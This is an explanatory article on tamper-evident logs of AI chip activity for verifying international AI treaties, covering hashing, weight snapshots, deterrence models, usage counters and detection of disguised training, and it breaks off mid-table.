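# Tamper-evident logs of AI chip activity for treaty verification: design requirements and limits

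## What a chip activity log is and why a treaty would need one

A tamper-evident log of AI chip activity is a record of what a specialised AI processor has computed, kept so that any later change or deletion can be detected. Researchers have proposed such logs to let rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. The operator of a data centre would keep detailed records of the work its chips do and give short fingerprints of those records to an outside body. That body's inspectors could later demand the original records and examine the hardware. As of December 2026, no treaty requires such a log and no state runs one.

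The literature uses the terms *prover* and *verifier*, which come from cryptography. The prover operates the chips and must show that it complies with the rules. The verifier, which may be a rival state or an international body, checks the prover's claims.

### Why rival states cannot take each other's word

Suppose two states fear what the largest AI systems might do and agree that neither will train one above a certain size. Both would rather hold back together than race. But each would gain most by training in secret while the other held back, and would lose most if the roles were reversed. So each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, unless the other finds out and responds. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies, each of which would lose ground by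 slowing down alone.

The same worry affects policy between states. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance would not say whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too.

Arms control has dealt with such dilemmas through verification. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses a United Nations definition of verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which introduced the idea of a chip activity log for this purpose, gives the START treaties on nuclear weapons as an example. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random, and in exchange could be certain that the United States kept to the same limits.

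Inspectors can recognise a missile, but a forbidden training run looks like a permitted one because both need the same hardware and, as Shavit points out, differ at most in their code and data. Electricity use reveals a large, busy facility, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Shavit's closest precedent is uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on their configuration and how long they run. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 left the centrifuges in use and relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check what states did with them.

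### Training runs and the chips behind them

An AI model consists largely of *weights*, often many billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* sets the weights. A computer runs the model on data, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions.

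Developers train models and run them (*inference*) on *AI chips*, specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips in a *cluster*, a group joined by fast links that works on a single model. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, as MIRI's *Summary* notes in discussing treaties. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development.) Even if a state truthfully declares that it uses a cluster only for inference, the hardware does not prove it.

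The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*, it takes. A *compute threshold* is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a run. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk. Shavit puts an H100 chip's speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days, which is nearly four months on 1,000 chips or less than twelve days on 10,000. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at their full rate.

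### Why the proposals centre on chips

A treaty could in principle limit algorithms, data or finished models instead of chips, but these are information, which people can copy and move without leaving much of a trace. Ansari summarises the case for chips in three properties. Chips are *detectable*, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power. They are *excludable*, because a government can refuse to export them, and *quantifiable*, because their operations add up to a number that a rule can refer to, although that number is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

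AI chips also depend on a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A verifier that watched these companies could follow new chips from the factory onwards. For existing chips, the paper cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. That is a much better starting point than anyone has for algorithms, but the 4.5 million untraced chips would be enough for a very large secret programme.

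Counting chips and locating them does not show what they compute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who had digital information from the data centres, worked there alongside the staff, questioned them and examined the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and four included monitoring mechanisms on the chip itself. But an inspector in a server hall sees racks of identical machines, and employees of a hostile government may have good reason to keep quiet. Inspectors would therefore have to rely heavily on the digital information, which the prover supplies.

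A verifier that trusts nothing the prover supplies has only one reliable option, which is to have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown of a facility as the last resort that always works, and they value activity checks for making shutdown unnecessary, so that permitted work can continue. This is the best reason for a treaty to include a log. States could ban all use of large clusters without a log, but they need evidence of what each cluster did if they want to ban some training while hospitals, companies and laboratories keep using the same chips.

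### Hashes, commitments and tamper evidence

Cloud companies already record the chip-hours, power draw and network use of their data centres to bill customers. A rival state has no reason to believe these records, because the company that keeps them can also edit them. Two ideas from computer security address this weakness.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and any change to the data gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin with 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the result begins with 185f8db3. A good hash function makes it infeasible to recover the data from its hash, or to find a second input that has the same hash.

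A *commitment* is a hash that one party hands over in advance. In January the prover sends the verifier the 64-character hash of "hello", which begins with 2cf24dba, and keeps the word secret until June. The verifier then asks for the word, computes its hash and compares the two. Only "hello" will pass, so the prover cannot substitute a different word. The verifier could discover a single word early by hashing every word in the dictionary, so a careful prover adds a long random string before hashing. One chip's share of a large model's weights runs to millions or billions of values, far too many to guess. Mittelsteadt suggested a related use in 2021, before the interest in training runs: inspectors would keep hashes of the approved software in a military drone and use them to detect later changes.

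A commitment lets the verifier detect any change made to a record after the prover hands over the record's hash, but it doesn't show that the record was true or complete at that point. To know that, the verifier has to trust the device that wrote the record, which sits in the prover's own building.

A *tamper-proof* device prevents interference, while a *tamper-evident* device may not prevent it but ensures that it leaves marks an inspector can find afterwards, as with the seal on a jar. Shavit doubts that chips can be made tamper-proof against a state. Hardware specialists generally accept that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and the prover has that access. MIRI similarly says that the security measures on present chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key a chip uses to identify itself. But most such attacks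 physically damage the chip, and Shavit expects that the prover would struggle to hide the damage from a later inspection. Ansari also considers tamper evidence the right standard for governance hardware and compares it with the assurance that IAEA inspections give.

Whether it is good enough to detect a violation after the fact depends on how long detection takes. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, that a verifier should detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Inspectors who discover a broken seal two years after a forbidden model went into service would not meet this standard.

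### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Shavit, then at Harvard University, combined these elements into a scheme with parts in three places.

- **On the chip.** *Firmware*, the low-level software built into a chip, saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and records a hash of it.
- **At the data centre.** The prover keeps a *training transcript* for every model: the settings, the ordered training data and the intermediate versions of the weights. The verifier uses it to check that the declared training really leads to the weights that the chip recorded.
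- **In the supply chain.** Chip-producing countries track each chip from the factory, so that the prover cannot build up a secret stock and declare only the rest.

The scheme depends on being able to identify a training run from the weights it produced. Data and settings determine the weights almost completely, and there are so many possible sets of weights that two different runs will practically never produce the same one. Shavit considers it plausible, though unproven, that a prover could not construct a false transcript that fits the recorded weights.

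Inspectors examine a random sample of the prover's chips. If the prover hides the logs of every chip used in a forbidden run, the sample will very likely include one of those chips. If the prover submits an invented transcript, it should fail the check against the recorded weights. A genuine transcript reveals the violation. A prover that refuses to cooperate draws suspicion, much as a company does when it turns away its auditors.

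Shavit assumes a *covert adversary*, one that will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant. This assumption fits a government that values the treaty, or at least its own reputation, and it means that a high chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. A government that is ready to leave the treaty openly is not a covert adversary, and against it a log can at best give early warning.

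The paper offers a high-level design and a list of unsolved problems. The scheme covers large training runs on specialised chips but not small runs on consumer hardware. It does not prevent anyone from copying a dangerous model once its weights exist. It also requires the chip owner to cooperate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) keeps this requirement, describing checks on the use of declared chips as mechanisms in which a known and legitimate prover cooperates with the authorities.

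### The situation in late 2026

For the first three years this was mostly a research topic. One of the most detailed treaty drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the FLOP used in training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use. It justified this much verification by the lack of trust between the parties.

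In July 2026, employees of the AI companies themselves published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi reproduced the text with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted preparation for a possible slowdown, not an immediate one. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favoured a deal similar to nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual constraint. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, calling on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

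Diplomacy has also moved, but towards other goals. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

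American analysts disagree about what the dialogue is for. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use it to prepare verification measures. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's own. Brookings objects that this would treat talks about reducing risk as if they were an arms control negotiation, and cites the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who sees the talks as a possible way to manage crises.

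Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. As Bessent described it, the commitment covers the use of AI in military operations and does not limit training, so there would be nothing to verify with a chip log. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own chip industry. If that effort succeeds, the supply chain will no longer run through so few firms, and tracking chips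 from the factory will depend far more on Beijing's cooperation. The two presidents plan to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The technology is not ready for a treaty either. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical means of checking them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test mechanisms that could later serve an AI agreement, such as estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to trusted servers. That would confirm where a chip is but not what it is computing. Research on verifying workloads is under way, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for many more teams to build reference designs for checking specific treaty claims. A log might also use on-chip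 FLOP counters. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these counters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. On that schedule, a programme that began now would reach wide coverage between 2032 and the end of 2034.

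## Turning treaty rules into requirements for the log

What a log has to record depends on the rule it supports. A treaty that caps the size of training runs needs different evidence from one that forbids using AI for fraud. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) nevertheless treats most rules as versions of one problem, in which the verifier has to find out which models, data and code ran on the chips and then test them for whatever property the treaty names.

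### The evidence that four sample rules need

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, it puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A meter that counted every operation in a data centre would not be enough to enforce this cap. A cluster of 1,000 H100s working at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. That total could come from one forbidden run, ten smaller runs, or a month of answering users' questions. From the total alone, the verifier can clear a cluster only if it was too small or too idle to reach the cap. For any other cluster, the verifier needs to know which operations went into which model and to follow each model from one job to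 the next. A developer could train a model for 6 × 10²³ FLOP, save the weights under a new name, and then train it for another 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the treaty bans large training runs but allows inference, the verifier needs to know what kind of work each cluster did. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so evidence that a chip held the same weights all month would support a claim of inference. Reinforcement learning complicates this because much of its computation is inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights according to the results. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes a shift from computing used for initial training towards computing used to run models. He argues that the effect on governance depends on whether the extra inference serves outside users or feeds a training programme inside the laboratory. To tell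 these apart, a verifier would have to learn where the outputs went.

To enforce a list of approved models, the verifier must identify the model behind each job. In the 2026 MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that a system might have to pass a standard set of tests before anyone deploys it, even inside the company that built it. The list could consist of hashes of the approved weights. A matching hash only shows that the prover has the approved model on file, so the verifier also needs evidence that this model produced the outputs. Cankaya would also register the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

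Verifying a ban on certain uses requires the most evidence. Cankaya's examples of such uses include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with dangerous chemistry or biology. A permitted request and a forbidden one can involve the same chip, model and number of operations, so the evidence has to include the inputs and outputs. For a ban on certain AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes running automated classifiers on the prompts, tool use and outputs of all inference. Because inference needs few chips, this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

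| Sample rule | What the verifier must establish | Evidence needed | Evasion that weaker evidence would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training FLOP | Total operations behind each model | Operations in each job, with the weights at its start and end | Splitting one run into several that each stay below the cap |
| Ban on large training, inference allowed | Whether any job contributed to new weights | Type of each job, weights in memory over time, destination of outputs | Passing off part of a reinforcement learning run as a service to users |
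| List of approved models | Which model produced each output | Hashes of weights and scaffold, tied to the job's outputs | Keeping an approved model on file while running another |
| Ban on certain uses | What each job did | Inputs and outputs of each job, with the model's identity | Running an approved model for a forbidden purpose |

Cankaya considers the covert misuse of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. He argues that a system that can detect it by re-running recorded work can also detect unapproved models and secret training. Some rules still cannot be verified. Baker and colleagues would check a rule that covers 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a small amount of computing could break the stricter rule.

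### Eight requirements

To prove that it ran no forbidden training, a state has to account for everything its chips did, whereas to prove that it ran a particular safety test, it only needs the record of that test. *Completeness* is therefore the first requirement for all four sample rules, and the log must cover idle time too. A small percentage of missing work can hide a large violation. One per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which at half speed would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, or sixteen times the cap in the MIRI draft. The tolerance for missing work should therefore be set in FLOP, not as a percentage. A state could also combine unrecorded work at declared sites with work at hidden ones, keeping each amount just below its limit. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each of these limits at half the overall limit.

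*Accuracy* means that the record matches the work. A log full of invented jobs could look complete. Entries also have to be specific enough that two different jobs never produce the same entry. Otherwise, the prover could run a forbidden job and declare a permitted one. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some way to audit declared training runs, and three of those five would re-run declared work.

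The verifier needs to know which chip produced each record and when, which is called *attribution*. Without it, the prover could use one genuine job to explain the work of two chips, or resubmit last month's records. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every *forward pass* (a single passage of an input through the model), along with the hardware and the time.

Such detailed evidence makes *confidentiality* harder to protect, because it could expose a company's model weights, its customers' messages and a government's military plans. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state has to reveal information to prove compliance, but believes that doing so makes it less secure. They plan for the hard case, in which a treaty covers AI that armies and intelligence agencies use for secret work. Cankaya proposes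 that no confidential data leave the prover's site, even in encrypted form. The verifier would receive hashes and, after an on-site check, a result in a format that both sides had agreed on.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for warning signs that are reliable and, following Nitze's standard, early. *Timeliness* is hard to achieve if the compute cap is low. Ten thousand H100s at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, so a monthly inspection would probably find a finished model. The warning would then be early enough only if the cheater still needed time to put the model to use. Old records still have some value. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to search them again with better software, so that a cheater would have to guess what future checks will look for.

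On *cost*, Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept a monitoring system priced at less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. The MIRI draft gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million. The monitoring budget would then be at most $31 million, and preferably no more than $3 million. Monitoring can also slow the data centre's service. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records the traffic on a data centre's outside cables. The device is meant to add as little delay as possible while handling millions of data packets a second, the minimum for one typical link.

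The log also has to work on *existing hardware*, because millions of chips are already in service and new designs take years to reach data centres. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to use parts that factories already make. The MIRI draft estimates that it would take two to five years of development before inspectors could confidently monitor chips from a distance, and perhaps one or two more to retrofit chips the authorities already track. This requirement conflicts with the need for accuracy. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error, but that external devices may be the best way to adapt the chips already installed.

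Finally, both sides have to accept the equipment *without a shared trusted supplier*. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any commercial vendor to resist foreign governments or its own government. Each side therefore needs a way to check the other's devices with equipment of its own. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover receives a copy of every hash sent to the verifier and can confirm that nothing else was sent with it.

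### How high a chance of detection is enough

No log will meet all of these requirements perfectly, so its designer has to decide how much risk of undetected cheating is tolerable. One way to do this is to use the covert-adversary model, on which Shavit's scheme rests. Aumann and Lindell (2010) introduced it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from private data. Cryptographers had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the protocol while trying to learn more than they should, or that an attacker will do anything. Protocols that withstand the second kind of attacker tend to be too slow to be practical. The covert adversary is a compromise between these assumptions, and Aumann and Lindell believed it was realistic in business, politics and diplomacy.

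Their definition includes a *deterrence factor*, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy could lead to successful cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. The designer chooses ε, and a higher value requires more computation. In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies can give an ε of 1/2, and ten can give about 9/10.

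Aumann and Lindell note that a cheater may weigh the risk against the benefit. Cankaya gives a rule for treaties: cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is five times the gain, any chance above one in five is enough, assuming the cheater keeps the gain even after detection. If the other parties can take the gain away, for example by having the forbidden model destroyed, a chance above one in six is enough. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition similarly requires that a cheater who gets caught learns nothing.

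A state that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each secret job has an independent 2% chance of detection, a programme of 50 jobs has a 64% chance of being detected at least once. But Cankaya warns that a state could rehearse its attack on a private copy of the monitoring equipment and wait until the attack worked reliably before using it. The real chance of detection may then be much lower than the designers estimated from their tests.

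The penalty for getting caught depends on the other parties to the treaty. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attack. If the parties are willing to impose only a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, a cheater who is certain to be caught still ends up no worse off than before.

As Cankaya points out, a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a bit, and a state that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear from being caught. Other countries also have to believe the accusation, since sanctions usually need the support of states that took no part in the inspection. *Calling Out Cheaters* notes that in the basic covert model, the honest party cannot prove to outsiders that cheating took place. The paper adds a certificate that the honest party can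 publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A treaty log would benefit from something similar.

The model fails for a state that is ready to leave the treaty openly, perhaps because it believes a few months of forbidden work will bring an advantage that outweighs any penalty. The MIRI draft accepts that its methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent open ones. To deal with those, it relies on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project. *Breakout time*, the time a state needs to build the forbidden system once it starts trying, then becomes the important quantity. A log does not lengthen it. Destroying the chips would, but the draft does not consider the benefit clearly worth the loss of their permitted uses.

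### Three sets of requirements compared

Baker and colleagues break verification down into four subgoals, each of which tests a claim by the prover:

- **1.A:** the declared uses of AI chips are accurate.
- **1.B:** those uses comply with the rules.
- **2.A:** declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** there are no large undeclared clusters.

A chip log mainly supplies evidence for 1.A and 2.A. It can provide material for the tests in 1.B, but it cannot establish 2.B because hidden chips keep no log. A rational cheater will choose the violation least likely to be detected, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal. If a log would expose 90% of secret jobs at declared sites but a hidden data centre has only a 10% chance of discovery, the cheater faces a 10% risk, which is too low to deter anyone in the example where the loss from being caught is five times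 the gain from cheating.

Cankaya starts from the monitoring system and asks what properties it needs, most of which are among the eight requirements above. He also wants checks to be automatic, because even sparse sampling would involve millions of jobs a day. The evidence should be detailed enough that the parties could change the rules without installing new equipment. He assumes that guards, cameras or sensors will watch the hardware continuously, because he does not expect seals alone to stop a capable state in the near future.

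Article VII of the MIRI draft would legally oblige parties to accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage at every declared cluster. The article lists possible methods, including inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, mechanisms on the chip, and declarations of work that inspectors can have re-run. A technical body chooses among them and may also restrict the speed of the links between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference.

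The article specifies what happens when the evidence is inadequate, though it sets no standard for the records. If the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance about what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and the body verifies that they stay off. Baker and colleagues mention a temporary pause only as one possible response to ambiguous findings. The MIRI rule gives operators a strong reason to keep good logs. It is weaker against the United States and China, the two most important parties, because the draft lets each veto the technical body's decisions. Either could block an order to switch off its own chips, although using the veto would arouse the suspicion that a covert adversary wants to avoid.

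The documents also address different scales of computing. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. Two thousand H100s at half speed perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days, so a log that only just met their needs could miss a run at several times the MIRI cap. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. By its calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

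### Whether total FLOP is enough

Researchers disagree about how detailed the first logs need to be. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing and its division between training and inference among the things verifiers can check now or soon. Harack and colleagues, however, judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

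Cankaya argues that such totals would not be sufficient against covert development or deployment, even if verifiers could measure them, because verifiers would learn little about which model ran or what it did. He therefore wants evidence of every workload, though he asked readers whether this was trying to do too much. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* replied that a near-term system needs only enough signal to raise a warning, and would rely mainly on *workload classification*, which estimates the type of work from coarse signs. Baker and colleagues treat this method as a supplement.

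Cankaya is right about lists of approved models and bans on certain uses, because a total cannot show whether a particular job was permitted. The commenter's case is stronger for limits on training. The MIRI draft says that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. The draft could concentrate on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That judgement is more than a year old, and the draft warns that monitoring will get harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement. A treaty that begins with training limits may therefore need rules on inference soon afterwards.

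Recording only totals in the meantime would be risky, because nobody could reconstruct the missing detail later. The prover could instead commit to a record of every workload from the start, while the verifier opens only a few. Some of these would be chosen at random, and the rest could be chosen because of coarse warning signs. The verifier would hold little more than hashes. The prover would bear most of the expense, because it would have to store the underlying data, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the treaty requires.

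## Recording activity on the chip itself

In Shavit's design, the firmware makes copies of a chip's weights, called *weight snapshots*. The chip updates its share of the weights after every training step, so a snapshot always contains an up-to-date result of the training run.

### How the chip takes a snapshot

1. At every clock cycle, there is a very small chance that the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
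2. The chip sends a copy of its weights to the *host*, the ordinary processor that controls it. The prover keeps this full copy in its own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the same weights, using a hash function that is public and agreed in advance.
4. The firmware writes the hash to permanent memory on the chip, which only the firmware can change. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, then waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

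The hash commits the prover to the full copy. Keeping hashes on the chip suits a data centre with no outside connection, but the verifier then learns nothing until an inspector reads the chip. If the chip sent its hashes to a server instead, each one would arrive almost immediately.

The timing has to be random because a prover that knew the schedule could load a harmless model's weights just before each snapshot and put the real ones back afterwards. Shavit also considers having the verifier's server request the snapshots, which could mean fewer are needed. But each request would pass through the prover's network, and the prover could swap the weights before letting it through.

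The firmware also has to find the weights. A chip's memory holds other data too, and different training programs put the weights in different places. The prover could declare which regions hold the weights. The firmware would log those regions along with the compiled program, and a later check would compare the program with its source code to confirm where it stores weights. Since the source code is a trade secret, this check needs its own protections. A more invasive solution is to have a server the verifier trusts inspect and sign each program in advance. The chip would run only signed programs. Apple uses a similar method to control which apps run on an iPhone.

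Shavit's example calculations use an average rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. At that rate, a chip has about a 95% chance of taking at least one snapshot in 30 days. A shorter run leaves evidence on fewer chips. At half speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's cap in 2.3 days, and only about 21% of them would take a snapshot in that time. The cluster would still take about 2,300 snapshots, and a single one can identify the run if the verifier can match it to a training transcript.

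Such sparse records suit a cap on training but not a ban on certain uses.

### Storage and interruptions

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip produces about 183 hashes in five years, which take up only about 6 kilobytes.

The full copies need far more space. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights could fill most of it. In 90 days, a chip would take about nine snapshots, or up to 720 gigabytes. For 100,000 chips, that is up to 72 petabytes, enough to fill 3,600 hard drives of 20 terabytes, or about one drive for every 28 chips. Keeping every copy for five years would take about 1.5 exabytes, or roughly three drives for every four chips.

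The prover could not save this space by deleting the copies and re-running the training when the verifier asks for them. Shavit expects that a second run would not reproduce the weights exactly, so the hashes would not match. Documenting inference takes less space, because a chip that holds the same weights in the same arrangement all quarter logs the same hash each time, and the prover needs only one copy.

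Interruptions are a bigger problem for large training runs because the chips work in step, so if one freezes, the others may have to wait. An H100's link to its host carries at most about 64 gigabytes a second, so copying its full memory takes at least 1.25 seconds. With 10,000 chips, there would be about 1,000 interruptions a day, and the run would lose about 20 minutes. With 100,000 chips, it would lose more than three hours a day, or about 14% of its time, which is above the 1% to 10% that Cankaya thinks operators would tolerate for the total overhead of monitoring. Copying only the weights would shorten each pause if they fill only part of the memory.

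Shavit recommends taking as few snapshots as reliable detection allows. Cutting the rate to 0.01 a day would bring the loss for 100,000 chips back to about 20 minutes. But only about 26% of them would hold a snapshot after 30 days, so inspectors would have to examine more chips.

Ansari places this kind of scheme among mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### Estimating FLOP from usage counters

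The H100 already has counters for its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power use. Reading them reveals no weights or training data. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering a chip but the weakest against a determined adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging. The alternatives he describes need new hardware. One is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each counting down a usage allowance. Another is to put a separate processor beside the chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor its instructions and data traffic.

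In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing counters measure a chip's work. They wanted to find wasted capacity in large clusters. Their method multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the chip's *tensor cores* (the units that multiply matrices) are busy by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the tensor cores are busy half the time and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip is working at about 40% of its peak rate.

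A formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* turns this utilisation into total FLOP:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A thousand H100s, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, perform about 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation, just above the MIRI cap. At 38% utilisation, they perform about 0.97 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below it. In controlled tests, the estimates by Pedersen and colleagues came within two percentage points of the true utilisation, so a verifier could not tell whether this cluster had exceeded the cap.

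The match was looser across 608 real training jobs, where the correlation between the counters' estimates and the utilisation that the training software reported was 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation when the counters indicated 26%, because it used the wrong formula for an unusual model design. A verifier that relied on the developer's figure would have overestimated utilisation by about a factor of two.

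Even when its utilisation figures are accurate, the method does not record the number format, which matters because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The prover would have to show that the extra operations were repeats and not a second, secret run.

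Usage figures also help to test whether a log is complete. Baker and colleagues suggest including in each record the chip-hours used and comparing the total with what the known chips could deliver. If the prover says its chips ran almost continuously, any job missing from the log leaves chip-hours the prover cannot explain.

### Detecting disguised training

Usage readings can also help tell training from other work. Ansari reported in April 2026 that software had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that nobody had systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work.

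Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic to and from the host. Taking these readings did not measurably slow the chips. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference runs, and the other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

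Their classifier is a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It relies heavily on patterns over time because fixed measures overlap too much between training and other workloads. When the researchers compared workloads by the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training fell within the range typical of training.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs held out from its training data. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At that rate, a site using 100,000 chips for permitted work would have about 3,000 of them flagged at any moment. The verifier could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more training.

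The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. They tested 20 families of strategies. Each range in the table covers the strategies in one class, and the last column gives the results for strategies that were not in the classifier's training data.

| Class of evasion | Detection after training on undisguised work only | Detection after training on other disguises |
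|---|---|---|
| Manipulating how busy the chip looks | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 18% | 98% |
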